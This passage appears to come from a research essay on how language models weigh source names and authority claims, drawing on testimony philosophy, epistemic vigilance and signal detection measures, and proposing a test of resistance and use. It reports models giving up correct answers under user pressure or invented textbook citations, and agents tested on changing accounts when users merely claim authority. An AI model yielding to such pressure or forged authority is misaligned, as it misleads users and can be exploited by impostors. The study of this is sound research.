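A model can also reach the right estimate for a bad reason. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' estimates with Bayesian ones, found that pressure from a user increased the error of models that had already changed their estimates too much. The same pressure usually reduced the error of models that had changed their estimates too little, because it happened to push them in the right direction.

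### The case for deference

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, much of our knowledge of history, science and politics comes from testimony, meaning other people's statements. Philosophers disagree about whether we need independent grounds for believing testimony.

Reductionists say that I may believe the water agency only if my own observation or reasoning gives me grounds to think it reliable. Anti-reductionists, following the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe people unless we have a reason not to. One of their arguments is that a shared language could hardly have developed if most statements were false, because nobody could have learned what the words meant.

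If a language model could rely only on first-hand evidence, it would have very little to go on. It learned most of what it knows from text that people wrote, and it usually can't check a claim directly, for example by testing the water an agency has reported on. A reductionist could reply that the model can still compare many independent texts and learn which sources tend to be right. Either view allows the model to trust the agency.

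Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, point out that other people are mistaken no more often than we are, and know things that we don't. The greater danger is that their interests differ from ours, so they may want to mislead us. People therefore need epistemic vigilance, meaning ways to monitor who is telling them something and whether it is plausible.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going and pay more attention when someone behaves oddly.

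"Epistemic Vigilance" (Sperber et al., 2010) says that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that the informant has accurate information and intends to share it. Competence and benevolence depend on the topic and the situation. An expert on Japanese prints deserves less trust when selling one. Judging every case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness.

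The models tested by Schuster and colleagues favoured governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals, apparently relying on something like a general impression of each kind of source. This ranking is a sensible starting point when a model knows nothing else. It becomes a bias if the model keeps following it after learning that a particular agency has a poor record or a reason to mislead.

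### Labels that can be bought, forged or captured

The argument against deferring to a source label is that it may be weak evidence of who is speaking or whether they are honest. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, observe that claims about a source take no effort to make. Anyone can type "according to the verified source", and a model sees the same words whether or not anyone verified anything.

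Forgery changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose an organisation's name appears on 18 of every 100 true videos and 6 of every 100 false ones, a ratio of 3. If impostors add the name to another 12 of the false videos, the ratio falls to 1 and the name is no longer evidence either way. If they add it to another 30 instead, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the name is evidence that a video is false. The real organisation is as reliable as before, but a model given only the name can't distinguish its videos from the forgeries.

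Selling a label, as Twitter did with its blue mark, has a similar effect if dishonest buyers want it more than honest ones do.

Capture is harder to detect. A company might gain influence over a regulator and persuade it to play down a risk. The regulator's name and verification mark would still be genuine, and it might remain reliable on every other subject. In Sperber and colleagues' terms, it would still be competent but no longer benevolent on the one topic where the company's interests were at stake.

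*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested a system that stores statements and gives more weight to those it rates as reliable. When the reliability scores reflected how far each source deserved trust, the system scored 100, compared with 74.3 for one that believed the latest statement. When the researchers instead estimated reliability from confident wording, the method helped if confident statements tended to be right and did harm if they tended to be wrong.

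A label may also become less reliable over time if it is widely trusted without being checked. In *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, Sperber (2013) argues that people tell the truth largely because their listeners check what they say. If chatbots accepted every official-looking name, people would have more reason to forge one.

One protection is to confirm a source through a channel the source cannot write to. In a second experiment, Basta and colleagues had seven models act as customer-support agents, which were allowed to change an account only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the models never made the change without valid confirmation, whatever authority the user claimed. They also carried out at least 98% of requests from verified users. Some of these models had readily abandoned correct answers under pressure in the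 first experiment, so a clear rule and a trustworthy signal can make a large difference.

### What each design rules out

Researchers need to know that a source caused a response before asking whether the response is reasonable. The study designs used with models rule out different alternative explanations.

| Design | Example | Explanation it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same item with and without the cue | Huang and colleagues | Some sources' items are harder to judge | Any name might have the same effect |
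| Shuffled names | Huang and colleagues | The model links an account with its own claim | Which feature of the names matters |
| Invented facts and sources | Schuster and colleagues | The model already knows the fact or the source | Whether familiar facts show a smaller effect |
| Placebo note | *Authority Bias in Language Models* | Any extra note changes answers | Whether suggesting an answer is enough |
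| Right and wrong endorsements | Mammen and colleagues | The endorsement only disrupts the model | How much trust the endorser deserves |
| Hidden or swapped labels | Song and colleagues | The preferred source has better items | Whether the label is useful information |
| Internal intervention | *Authority Bias in Language Models* | A change in the prompt's text causes the effect | What the altered activation pattern represents |

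A placebo is more useful the more closely it matches the real cue. Kumar and Chopra used a factual note in the same format as their endorsement, and it flipped no more than 2.9% of answers, which shows that extra text alone has little effect. Dessai's card headed "alternative answer" was a closer control for authority because it also suggested an answer.

Researchers can combine these designs, but to show that a model trusted a source too much, they also need some measure of how much trust the source deserved.

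### More trusting or less discerning

Many tests use only false claims or wrong endorsements and count how often the model resists them, so a high score may only mean that the model rejects everything. *GeoContext* (2026), which tests whether models can confirm where a photo was taken, avoids plain accuracy because a model that always answered "no" would get every false location right without being able to tell one place from another.

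A low score is just as ambiguous. A source's name might make a model readier to call any claim true, or it might make the model worse at telling true claims from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two changes. It needs two rates:

- *H*, the hit rate, is the share of true claims that the model calls true.
- *F*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of false claims that the model calls true.

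The two formulas are:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, and is 0 if it can't. The criterion, *c*, measures how readily the model labels claims "true". It is negative if the model leans towards "true" and positive if it leans towards "false".

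In an invented example, two models perform identically without source names, and adding the names lowers both models' accuracy on false claims from 80% to 60%.

| | True claims called true (%) | False claims called true (%) | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, no name | 80 | 20 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Model A, with name | 92 | 40 | 1.66 | −0.58 |
| Model B, with name | 60 | 40 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

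Model A distinguishes true claims from false ones almost as well as before, but labels more claims true. Model B has become much worse at distinguishing them. Both models would get the same score on a test with only false claims.

Model A's shift might be correct. Suppose that half of all claims are true and that the name triples the odds of a claim being true, so three-quarters of the claims under that name are true. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best criterion is −ln(3)/*d*′, or about −0.65. A model using it would accept about 43% of the false claims under the name, slightly more than Model A does, but it would judge 84% of all claims under that name correctly, compared with 80% if it ignored the name.

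The best criterion changes when one mistake does more harm than the other. Someone deciding whether to drink the tap water should probably heed a warning that is only 20% likely to be true.

Models do shift their criterion in response to general information of this kind. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI after being told what share of the texts were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, and changed sensitivity by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. But the shift was often the wrong size. Training after the initial stage changed five of six model families from giving the stated share too little weight to giving it too much.

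The results for organisation accounts in Huang and colleagues' experiment look more like Model A's than Model B's, because the names lowered the scores on false videos and raised them on true ones. The belief score combines confidence with correctness, so it can't be converted into *d*′. Readers could calculate *d*′ if the paper reported how often each model rated true and false videos below 4.

Basta and colleagues applied the two formulas to seven models whose answers a simulated user challenged. A hit meant accepting a correction when the user was right, and a false alarm meant giving up a correct answer. Two GPT-6 models had sensitivities between 1.5 and 1.8, while four others were below 0.9. The seventh, Llama 3.3 70B, yielded to the user in at least 96% of cases, whether the user was right or wrong.

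When the user cited a textbook, five of the seven models deferred to the user more readily than when the user simply disagreed. Four also became worse at telling good corrections from bad ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so the citations should have helped any model that recognised them.

Telling models to change an answer only for good reasons had mixed results. When the user claimed authority, this instruction cut Llama's acceptance of wrong answers from 97% to 11%, but also cut its acceptance of right ones from 99% to 38%. For one of the GPT-6 models, it reduced both rates without improving sensitivity. This caution resembles the blanket scepticism that Pradhan and Goley described.

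Training people to spot misinformation can have the same effect. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a review of studies of Bad News, a game meant to teach players how misinformation works. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call news false without making them better at telling true news from false.

Sensitivity has its own weakness in Basta and colleagues' test. The user was right only on questions that the model had got wrong, and the model may have been less confident in those answers to begin with. It could therefore have changed its answer more often when the user was right without judging the correction itself. A better test would use the same questions in both conditions.

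### A test of resistance and use

*Authority Bias in Language Models* recommends measuring both whether models reject false claims and whether they use correct evidence. A suitable test could give a model questions about invented facts, each with two possible answers and evidence of known strength, such as a laboratory test that is right 80% of the time. A source with a stated track record would then endorse one of the answers.

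The correct response depends on how accurate the laboratory test and the source are. If the test gives answer A a probability of 80%, the odds of A are 0.8/0.2, or 4. If a source that is right 90% of the time endorses B, those odds are divided by 9, so the probability of A falls to about 31% and the model should switch to B. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the probability of A is still about 73% and the model should keep its answer.

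Each question would appear in several versions: with no endorsement, with a suggested answer attributed to nobody, and with the same answer endorsed by a reliable source, an unreliable source or one no better than chance. Every source would endorse the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another. Researchers would also vary whether the source's record came from the system or from the source itself, to test whether a source could mislead the model by overstating its own record.

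The test's two main results would be resistance and use. Resistance is how often the model keeps a correct answer when an unreliable source endorses the wrong one. Use is how often it corrects a wrong answer when a reliable source endorses the right one. A model that ignored every source would score 100% for resistance and 0% for use, and a model that followed every source would do the reverse. The same answers would also give *d*′ and *c* for each kind of source.

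Cases where a reliable source is wrong need separate treatment, because following it may be the best choice. For these, researchers should compare the model's stated probability with the one from Bayes' rule. Across all the sources, they could fit this line:

change in log-odds towards the endorsed answer = *a* + *b* × ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

Here *r* is the share of questions the source gets right. The ideal model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. A positive *a* means the model moves towards any suggestion, even from a source no better than chance, and a *b* below 1 means it responds too little to differences in reliability. The two models tested by Guo and colleagues would have *b* values of only about 0.24 and 0.07.

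The test would need many questions. With 400 in each condition, a rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points.
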